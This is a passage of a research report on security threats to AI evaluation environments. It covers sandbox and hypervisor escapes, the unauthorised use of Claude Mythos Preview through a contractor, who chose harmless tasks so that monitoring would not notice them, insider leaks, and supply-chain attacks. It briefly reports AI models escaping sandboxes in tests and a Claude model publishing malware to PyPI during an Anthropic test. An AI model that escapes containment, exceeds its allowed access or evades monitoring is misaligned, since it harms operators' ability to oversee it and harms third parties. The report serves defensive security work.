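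The exposed details help an attacker choose a method, though they don't give access to the host by themselves. Code in Daytona's containers could read the host's kernel version and processor microcode revision, which together indicate whether the host has the patches for Spectre and Meltdown.

The number of published flaws in a piece of software depends as much on how hard people have looked as on how safe the software is. libkrun has none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it and no sign that its developers use fuzzing (automated testing with huge amounts of malformed input), so they leave it out of their ranking for this measure. gVisor has three published flaws, and a public service fuzzes it continuously. Containers are also exposed to flaws in the host's kernel, and the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for all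 five engines together.

The largest differences were in patching, and they came from the products rather than the engines they run on. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's developers had usually fixed the problem months before it received a public identifier. But arrakis, one of the products, still installed a version of Cloud Hypervisor from early 2025, although 12 newer releases had come out, two of which fixed serious flaws.

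e2b's default version of Firecracker was in the range affected by the April flaw 44 days after the repair. That finding is less alarming than it looks, because the flaw matters only to operators who have turned on the faulty feature. Still, the results mean that a buyer cannot judge a sandbox by its type. arrakis has the stronger kind of boundary and an old engine, while Daytona has the weaker kind and a current one.

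Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that one operator runs untrusted code on machines that it owns and trusts. They exclude other customers on the same host, processor leaks and attacks on the management layer. Their results therefore apply to attacks that start inside the sandbox. If an evaluation runs in a rented cloud, an intruder might instead start in another customer's VM or already control the host.

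### Starting inside the guest

An attacker usually needs administrator rights in the guest to exploit an escape flaw. The ESXi flaws, Januscape and the Firecracker flaw all require them. A model under test may have these rights from the start, since arrakis and microsandbox run the agent's commands as the administrator by default. An outsider has to get into the guest first, as the attackers in the Huntress case did. Escape tests for AI models, such as SandboxEscapeBench, leave out that step.

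The value of the host to an attacker depends on what else runs there. If the host of a tool sandbox runs only that sandbox, the attacker gets a machine with no model weights on it. But a laboratory that runs hundreds of tests at once will probably put many sandboxes on each host. The attacker could then read or alter the other tests, and might find credentials that the host uses to report to the management layer.

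### Starting in a neighbour's virtual machine

Cloud providers commonly put VMs from several customers, or *tenants*, on one physical machine. An attacker can become a tenant by renting a VM, and then has administrator rights in it without breaking into anything. If the hypervisor has an escape flaw, the attacker can move from this VM to the host, and from there into another tenant's VM.

SecurityWeek quotes the researcher Kim as saying that someone who had rented a single cloud VM could use Januscape to "take over the host and all the guests on it". VirtFusion, which makes software for hosting companies, gives its customers the same warning in *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* and tells them to patch and restart affected hosts as a priority.

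Pwn2Own, a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, offers a bonus for this attack. Its 2026 rules add $50,000 for an entry that escapes to the hypervisor and then also runs code in a separate VM on the same host. Thach's ESXi attack won the bonus in May 2026, showing that it can work against a current product.

Suppose an attacker rents a VM on the same host as a laboratory's tool sandbox. The same flaw could let the attacker's code escape from the VM and break into the sandbox, so repairing it to stop models from escaping also keeps this attacker out. A model that escapes from a sandbox on a shared host could also reach the VMs of unrelated companies. If the attacker's VM shares a host with the weights server, the attacker may be able to read the weights from the server's memory.

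An attacker in one VM may be able to read another VM's data without escaping. Foreshadow, a processor flaw, allowed this through the core the two VMs shared, even when the hypervisor was working as designed.

The attacker also has to get onto the same physical machine as the target, and cloud customers cannot normally choose their machine. In 2009 Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that, for a few dollars, an attacker had about a 40% chance of placing a VM beside a chosen target on Amazon's cloud. Providers have changed their systems since, so the figure is a poor guide to today's odds. A laboratory can remove the problem by paying for hosts that no other customer uses. Attacks by neighbouring customers are known mainly from demonstrations, whereas criminals and spies have repeatedly attacked through the management layer.

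### Starting on the host or in the management layer

Ordinary virtualisation protects the host from the guest, but not the guest from the host. The host allocates the guest's memory and stores its virtual disk as a file. It can pause the guest, copy it or start a modified version of it. An intruder who controls the host or the management layer therefore does not need an escape flaw to get into the guest.

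The severity scores vendors give flaws reflect this assumption. In June 2023 VMware fixed a flaw that let an attacker who controlled an ESXi host run commands inside its guests without the guests' passwords. VMware scored it 3.9 out of 10, a low rating, because the attacker must already control the host, but Google's security unit Mandiant had caught a Chinese espionage group using it.

Flaws in management software can get higher severity scores than escapes. The July 2026 advisory that repaired Thach's escape also covered two flaws in vCenter, VMware's management server. WA SOC's *Multiple VMware Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Western Australia's government security centre, lists the vCenter flaws at 9.8 and the escape at 9.3. These were flaws that researchers reported, not known intrusions.

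Intruders have reached the management layer in several known cases:

- In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that intruders had entered a console for Kubernetes, a widely used container orchestrator, at the carmaker Tesla. The console had no password. The intruders used Tesla's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- In April 2024 MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, disclosed an intrusion into its network for research and prototyping. Attackers working for a state got in through flaws in a remote-access product, then used a compromised administrator account to reach MITRE's VMware systems. They later ran VMs of their own there, hidden from the usual management view.
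- In July 2024 Microsoft reported that several ransomware groups had used a flaw in the way ESXi checked administrators' rights. It gave them full control of hosts that took their accounts from a company's Windows network. Broadcom had released a repair for the current version.
- In July 2025 Google described a criminal group that telephoned company help desks, posed as employees and had passwords reset until it controlled vCenter. The group could then copy the disks of VMs and encrypt the hosts. It used no software flaw.

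MITRE's case most resembles an AI evaluation, because the network existed for experiments and the attackers probably wanted information, not a ransom. The Tesla case required almost no skill, and the help-desk calls required persuasion more than technical knowledge. RAND's weaker classes of attacker could manage either. Developing a new escape from ESXi takes a specialist, or the money to buy a specialist's work.

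Replacing a container with a small VM would not have stopped any of these intruders. In the imaginary evaluation, an intruder who took over the account that manages the tool sandboxes could read their files and alter the images that new ones start from. If the same account managed the weights server, the intruder could copy that server too, whichever engine in the table the laboratory had chosen. Confidential VMs, whose memory the processor protects even from the host, are meant to take some of this power away from whoever runs the machine.

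## How have insiders, contractors and outside testers provided access?

An outside attacker usually has to take over an account before using the management layer. Employees, contractors and outside testers already have accounts from the developer. The closest public case to a break-in at a dangerous model's test environment began with one of these accounts.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

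Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 further organisations.

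Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) said the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

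The forum was a Discord channel whose members looked for information about unreleased models. According to an extract of Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member had permission to use models and evaluation software for contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, which a data breach at the AI training startup Mercor had revealed. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons.

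The group reportedly used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's source said that the members wanted to play with new models, not cause harm, and that they could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. From the extract, the source appears to be the contract worker, who would know the events first-hand but would also have good reason to make them sound harmless. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it can't confirm what the group had done in the previous two weeks or that it had access to other models.

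Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". A small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group's requests must have reached the servers that run Mythos, so Anthropic presumably meant that the group got no further than sending requests to them. The company made its statement as soon as the story appeared, so it reflects only the start of an inquiry.

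Accounts differ on when the access ended. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group could still use the model. Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI* reports that the access lasted two weeks before somebody cut it off. Two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published, so Anthropic may have acted on the story. But Inblix's short second-hand summary is weak evidence for the date.

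In this case, restricted access failed at a supplier. No one has reported that it involved a breach of Anthropic's own systems or a theft of the weights. The group gained access to a model, as METR's thieves had done a month earlier, but this one was not on general sale. Anthropic still had the only copy of Mythos, as far as anyone has reported, and it could cancel the account.

The reports don't make clear whether the contract worker's permission covered Mythos. If it covered only other models, then the system failed to check each request against the models that person was allowed to use, and knowing the address was enough. Anthropic would then need a stricter check. If the permission did cover Mythos, the check worked and the worker shared access with strangers, so Anthropic would need to give fewer people access or supervise them more closely.

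Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His explanation does not fit the reported route, which was through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic. He also concluded that China must already have obtained Mythos, but this was a guess based on how easily a Discord group had obtained it.

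In October 2026, AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Outside researchers at Cathedral ran the agents. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

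### A suspicion about China

In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and Fable 5, its public version with added safeguards, to US citizens. Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the reason was Anthropic's refusal to fix a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

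Suspicion may fall on an approved partner. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes a Wired report that US officials objected to SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, over alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Telecom was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June, and that Anthropic removed it as soon as the White House asked. SK Telecom denied having ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, although its parent group has large business interests there. If officials were worried only about SK Telecom, the case involved no break-in, only a dispute over whom Anthropic should have approved.

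### Insiders who took know-how and insiders who passed on models

Passwords and login checks do little to stop insiders, and much of what insiders do looks like ordinary work. Some insiders at AI companies have taken knowledge of how to build models, while others have passed on a model itself or access to one. What the recipient can do next depends on which of these they receive.

The best-documented theft of know-how happened at Google. In January 2026 a US federal jury convicted a former engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models, including their hardware and the software that runs them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), who cite the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, note that the published details do not show whether the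 theft let anyone reproduce a model. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI.

Stolen documents of this kind contain no model, so whoever receives them still has to buy the computers, collect the data and do the training. But the company can't get the knowledge back, and it may never find out how much the documents helped a rival.

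The known model leaks came from outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week the full weights were on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. Both leaks let strangers run a model without going through its developer, which the Mythos group is not reported to have been able to do.

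Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. Meta did not intend the leak, but whoever uploaded the files did so on purpose and probably had permission to have them. Staff training can reduce accidents, but it does little to stop someone who has decided to share a file.

These cases are too few to show how common insider theft is. Most became public because prosecutors or a company went to court, or because anyone could download the leaked file. Outsiders can't count thefts that a company handles by quietly dismissing the thief. Insiders can also sabotage a model, as the intern in the Chinese news account allegedly did.

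Outside firms also make honest mistakes. In July 2025 Business Insider found that a contractor had left open a folder listing websites for workers to use, or avoid, when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues report no evidence that anyone misused it. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached the open internet in four evaluations because Irregular's test environment had internet access that Anthropic believed was off.

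### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues studied which risks different kinds of access for outside testers create. Between October and December 2025 they held three online workshops for testers, AI companies, security specialists and policy experts, and consulted 39 experts in total. The study covers testing of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, by outside companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and open models.

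Google helped pay for the study and is one of the companies that decide how much outside testers may see, so it has a stake in the argument over access. The study states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Its recommendations do not plainly favour developers. They include an agreed definition of adequate access, and they make developers responsible for every technical control.

The study names seven categories of risk:

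- *Model theft*: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation*: someone changes the model, for example by inserting a backdoor or removing its safeguards.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
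- *Accidental exposure*: sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- *Credential compromise*: someone obtains and uses a tester's login.
- *Access persistence*: a tester's access outlasts the agreed period and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of several of these risks.

The study then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it clearly helps, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings, which the study calls indicative, come from research, public incidents and expert opinion. A dash marks an unrated combination.

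| Access given to the tester | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
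| Settings, such as standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The study gives six kinds of access in its summary and seven in its definitions, and this matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from test data. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and it is the only kind of access they rate high for weaponisation. They rank sending requests and seeing test results as the least risky overall.

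The Mythos group could only send requests. Its case shows a limit of the ratings, which depend on the kind of access but not on the model. The same row covers an ordinary chatbot and a model that finds unknown software flaws, although a stolen login to the second is far more dangerous. The row for test results has a similar weakness, because the results of a cybersecurity test may include unfixed flaws in other people's software.

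The matrix's row for tools and outside connections is the closest to a tool sandbox, since it covers running code, network access and login tokens. It has only two ratings, one for hostile instructions in material the model reads and one for backdoors in connected tools. The row has no rating for stolen credentials, although the study elsewhere lists them as a risk of the same kind of access. The matrix would therefore be of little help in protecting a sandbox from intruders.

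The evidence behind the ratings is also thin. Most of the study's examples come from outside third-party testing, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They present the matrix as a first version for others to correct as companies report more incidents.

### The case for letting testers see more

Hurel and colleagues borrow a scale with three levels of access from Jacob Charnock and others. With *black-box* access, the tester sends requests and sees the answers. *Grey-box* access adds partial information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune it. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

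Black-box testers can try only a limited number of requests, and their own assumptions shape which ones they choose. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that these testers may also misjudge why a model behaves as it does, because they cannot see how the developer built it. Barnett and Thiergart's argument depends on testers having an advantage over real attackers, and deeper access, such as the right to fine-tune, also gives them that advantage.

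Outside testing is also useful because a company under commercial pressure to release a model may have blind spots in its own tests, even when it means well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this argument. Companies that sign it promise independent testers sufficient access, including to model internals and versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code does not define how much access is sufficient.

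The UK government reported in September 2025 that outside testers struggled to get the information they needed, partly because developers worried about commercial secrets and security. Some large companies have given outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A developer that refuses access for security reasons also avoids unwelcome findings, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

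### The case for caution

Each outside tester brings employees, accounts and computers that the developer does not control. Nevo's arithmetic about employees also applies to organisations. If a developer gives access to 150 organisations, about the number that joined Project Glasswing in June, and each independently has a 99.5% chance of keeping strangers out, the chance that all 150 succeed is only about 47%. Even though each organisation is careful, it is more likely than not that at least one lets a stranger in.

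Testers learn most from a version of the model without safeguards, and an intruder who uses a tester's login gets the same version. White-box access can also expose the weights to theft. A small testing organisation may be easier to break into than the developer, which probably spends far more on security.

Giving testers deep access conflicts less with preventing theft when they don't need to hold anything worth stealing. Testers can do deeper work without creating another copy of the weights if they study them on the developer's machines, in an environment that does not allow copying. Hurel and colleagues recommend arrangements of this kind, including hardware-protected enclaves and systems from which testers cannot export files.

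These arrangements make the tester depend on the developer. A developer that hosts the test can watch it, and could train the model to do well on the questions. The tester must also trust that the hosted model is the one the developer will release. A login that gives white-box access is more useful to a thief than one that only sends requests, even if nobody can use it to copy the weights.

### Proposals meant to satisfy both sides

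Hurel and colleagues sort their controls into technical measures, procedures and contract terms. The Mythos case gives a rough idea of which would have helped:

| Proposed control | Would it have helped in the Mythos case? |
|---|---|
| Logins that expire automatically | Probably not, because the worker reportedly still had a current role |
| Two-step login and hardware security keys | Only if someone else used the worker's login without help |
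| Monitoring for unusual activity | Possibly, but the group chose harmless tasks to avoid notice |
| Permission limited to the task | Yes, if the worker's task did not include Mythos |
| Security check of the contractor before it gets access | Possibly, if the check covered how its staff used their logins |
| Duty to report a breach | Only after the contractor had noticed |

Limiting each worker's permission to the assigned task looks the most useful of these. Requests for any other model would then fail, even if the worker knew its address. METR already ties access to a person's groups, so this is neither new nor especially difficult. Monitoring would also work better if it flagged use without a matching assignment, since the group avoided requests that a cyberattack filter would catch.

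Another option is to vet people before giving them access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in February 2026, checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models for defensive work, but it does not cover other kinds of testing. Vetting also happens once, and a person who passes can share access later. The Mythos worker may well have passed any check that the contractor or Anthropic carried out.

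Other proposals would make access decisions more consistent. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to use one scale of access levels and match the level to the purpose of each test, so that nobody gets white-box access for a test that needs only the model's answers. They also suggest that AI companies share information about access-related incidents, as technology companies do through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. These reports could replace some of the guesswork in the matrix with evidence of which controls fail.

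The list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, although the study rates the access that allows it as the most dangerous. It also assigns every technical control to the developer and none of the others to the tester alone, although testers run many of their own machines. In the METR theft, the model's developer could have capped spending on the stolen key, but only METR and its researcher could have secured the machine that held it.

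Under the study's proposal, developers could also assess a tester's security before granting access. A demanding assessment would keep out testers who cannot protect what they receive, but it would favour large firms over small research groups and academics, who may have fewer commercial ties to the developers they test.

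## How can software, data and service suppliers let an intruder in?

The group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission reportedly worked out where to find the model using data stolen from Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor had been attacked through LiteLLM, a free software library. A *supply-chain attack* is an intrusion through software, data, hardware or a service that the victim trusts. The attacker doesn't have to get past the victim's logins or network limits, because the victim installs the attacker's code during ordinary work.

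### What a test environment takes in

Programmers rarely write all the code they run. They install *packages*, ready-made pieces of software, from public collections called registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages automatically install others, so a team may run code from hundreds of strangers without having chosen most of it. An AI testing environment also takes in many things other than packages.

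| What comes in | Why testers trust it | What a compromise could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Registries are the normal source, and millions of others use the same packages | Whatever the program that installs them can read, which may include keys to models |
| Container images | They come from well-known projects and save building each sandbox by hand | Every sandbox that starts from the image |
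| Model files | Anyone testing a downloadable model has to load it | The server that loads the file, and the test result if the model has a hidden behaviour |
| Datasets | They contain the test questions and reference answers | The machine that processes them, and the scores |
| Serving software | Many companies use the same open-source programs to run models | The weights, users' requests and stored keys |
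| Drivers and GPU tools | Graphics processors do not work without them | The host, and so every sandbox on it |
| Hardware | Few buyers can inspect a chip | Potentially everything the machine processes |
| Cloud services | The provider runs the machines and the logins | The management layer and anything stored there |
| Testing and data firms | They have specialists whom the developer lacks | Their logins, and what they know of the developer's plans |

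The damage a malicious component can do depends on where it runs. A malicious package finds no model key in the tool sandbox, but in the control program it may find the key and an open internet connection.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface, so the computers that run it often hold keys to those models. It had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on Mozilla.ai's blog. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The added code sent the attackers passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machines where it ran. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

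In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say they think this began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated release system did not fix which version of it to use. The system also ran every step in one shared environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. Once the compromised copy of Trivy ran, it could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

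SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) repeats an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines. The headline overstates the evidence, because CloudSEK reconstructed who had been exposed rather than counting confirmed infections, and said its figures need independent verification.

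Mercor was the first company to confirm a breach, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a log of the attacks blamed on the hacking group TeamPCP. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how the gang had obtained the data. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain it, but this is the least well-supported part of the published account.

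The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts the claimed theft at 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It dates the malicious packages to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own record, which gives times to the minute, dates them to 24 March. According to a lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to fraud.

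AI developers worried more about what Mercor knew of their work. Mercor's customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its files may have shown how they select and label training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but carried on, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. The security firm Halborn (2026) says that the data included Anthropic's naming conventions and that the Mythos group used them. This matches Bloomberg's account, but Halborn may have taken the claim from Bloomberg.

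If that is right, a compromised scanner contributed to the unauthorised use of a restricted model through two other suppliers. The names alone would not have been enough, since the group also had a contract worker's access. But Anthropic could not have found the problem by reviewing its own software, and could not have repaired it.

Mercor hired outside investigators and said it had contained the incident. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation nine months earlier, although it had lost Meta's business because of the breach. The breach does not seem to have deterred investors much.

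In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to gain control of all the project's code repositories, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Another malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Access to models was therefore one of the attacker's goals, or at least one of the first things they checked.

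### Packages that reached OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI has disclosed two attacks through software packages that got into its systems. The first involved Axios, a JavaScript library. Axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week, and experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how, on 31 March 2026, the automated process that signs the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of the library. That process had access to the certificate that shows an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have signed their own program as if it were ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the steps in the process that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but replaced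 it anyway.

In May, a self-spreading attack called Mini Shai-Hulud began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. Attackers published 84 malicious files under 42 of its package names, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for building software securely. The attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that those employees could access, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced those too.

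After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started setting its computers to refuse very new packages. The two infected machines did not yet have this setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

OpenAI found no sign in either case that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property. Still, internal source code is closer to the weights than anything outsiders normally see, and RAND counted each such step toward the weights as a success for the thief.

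The same attack also affected Mistral, the French model developer. Malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call its models appeared on both registries, and the one on PyPI stayed up for about three hours, according to Mistral (2026). The npm versions could not run because they referred to a missing file. Mistral traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. Evaluators who compare several companies' models routinely install packages like these. Malicious packages can also come from AI models. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* that a Claude model published malware on PyPI during an Anthropic test.

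### A fake OpenAI model

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a page on Hugging Face that imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released. The description was nearly a copy of OpenAI's, but with an added instruction to run a file that installed password-stealing software. The page had reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

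Few of those 244,000 downloads are likely to have caused infections. HiddenLayer considers the count "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-made patterns. To be infected, a victim also had to run a file from the page on a Windows computer. HiddenLayer gives no figure for victims, so the count mainly shows how easily someone can fake popularity, which people use to help decide what to trust.

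The page would probably not have fooled a careful laboratory, because test environments mostly run Linux and an evaluator would look for OpenAI's model under OpenAI's name. It is better evidence of a risk to individual researchers, whose own computers may hold keys to much more important systems. HiddenLayer also found six pages with nearly identical malware under another account, some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

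### Flaws in model-serving software

Serving software loads a model's weights and answers requests, so a flaw in it threatens the server that holds the weights. In 2026 a critical flaw in vLLM, one of the most widely used programs of this kind, let an attacker take over the server by sending a request with a single malicious media file. The flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 and was fixed in version 0.14.1, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-22778*.

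In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in SGLang, a rival serving program, that let a malicious model file run code on the server that loaded it. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Other serving programs had already needed fixes for flaws of the same type. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had received neither a reply nor a fix from SGLang's developers.

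On 30 July CERT/CC published six more flaws. One could let an outsider copy all of a model's weights from a server whose operator had set no access keys. Another let an attacker's code run when the server loaded weights from a malicious Hugging Face page. Again, no fix was available at publication, and CERT/CC advised operators to keep the software off untrusted networks. A later update fixed these flaws, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*. Action1 sells patching software, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it also notes that several of the flaws work only with particular features or settings enabled.

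CERT/CC reported no attacks, and no frontier developer is known to have lost weights this way. The flaws most directly affect evaluators of downloadable models, who run the models themselves and often use this software. An intruder who controlled an evaluator's server could falsify results or move on to other machines. Stealing the weights of these models hardly matters because anyone can download them, but for a secret model, the flaw that lets an intruder copy weights would be the most serious.

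### Which cases touched a frontier developer

| Case | What the attackers reached | Frontier developer touched? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | The process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps | Yes, directly |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Two OpenAI computers and some code repositories; packages published by Mistral | Yes, directly |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A supplier's files about its customers | Yes, through the supplier, to an unconfirmed extent |
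| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Users' cloud credentials | None known |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Windows users who ran a file | None known |
| vLLM and SGLang flaws, 2026 | Nothing known; researchers reported the flaws | None known |

No published case shows an intruder reaching the sandbox or the weights of a dangerous model through a supplier. In most of these cases, the attackers wanted credentials in bulk and took whatever they found on their victims' machines. A spy targeting one laboratory would act more quietly and might choose a supplier that several laboratories share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly used the same testing firm before their 2026 incidents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). Those incidents began with models rather than intruders, but a break-in at such a firm could expose several developers at once.

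### Defences, and where each one stops

*Pinning* a component means naming the exact version to install, preferably by a checksum of its contents, so that a substitute under the same name does not match. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. OpenAI's signing process used a movable label instead, and so fetched the bad version of Axios. But pinning does not help if the chosen version was already compromised. It also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the pin, as happened with the engine in the arrakis sandbox.

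Many teams therefore wait a set period before accepting a new version. The malicious LiteLLM and Mistral packages were online for 40 minutes to three hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided all of them. The delay also holds back urgent fixes unless someone makes exceptions. It works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait, which is likely for an easily noticed password stealer but much less likely for code that does nothing until it reaches a particular target.

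A *private mirror* is an organisation's own copy of the public packages it uses. It gives the organisation one place to inspect and block what comes in. A mirror that copies new versions automatically also copies the malicious ones, and may keep supplying them after the public registry has deleted them. For this reason, Mistral told its users to check their mirrors, caches and base images.

With *signing*, the publisher attaches a code to a file that only the holder of a secret key or a verified identity can produce. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. A signature shows who released a file but not whether the file is safe, and an attacker who has taken over the signer can use it to make a malicious file look genuine.

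*Provenance records* go further by stating which source code and which build system produced a package. In the TanStack attack, the best public test of these records, the malicious packages passed because the attackers ran their code inside TanStack's real build process and used its publishing identity. The resulting records were genuine and named the right repository and process.

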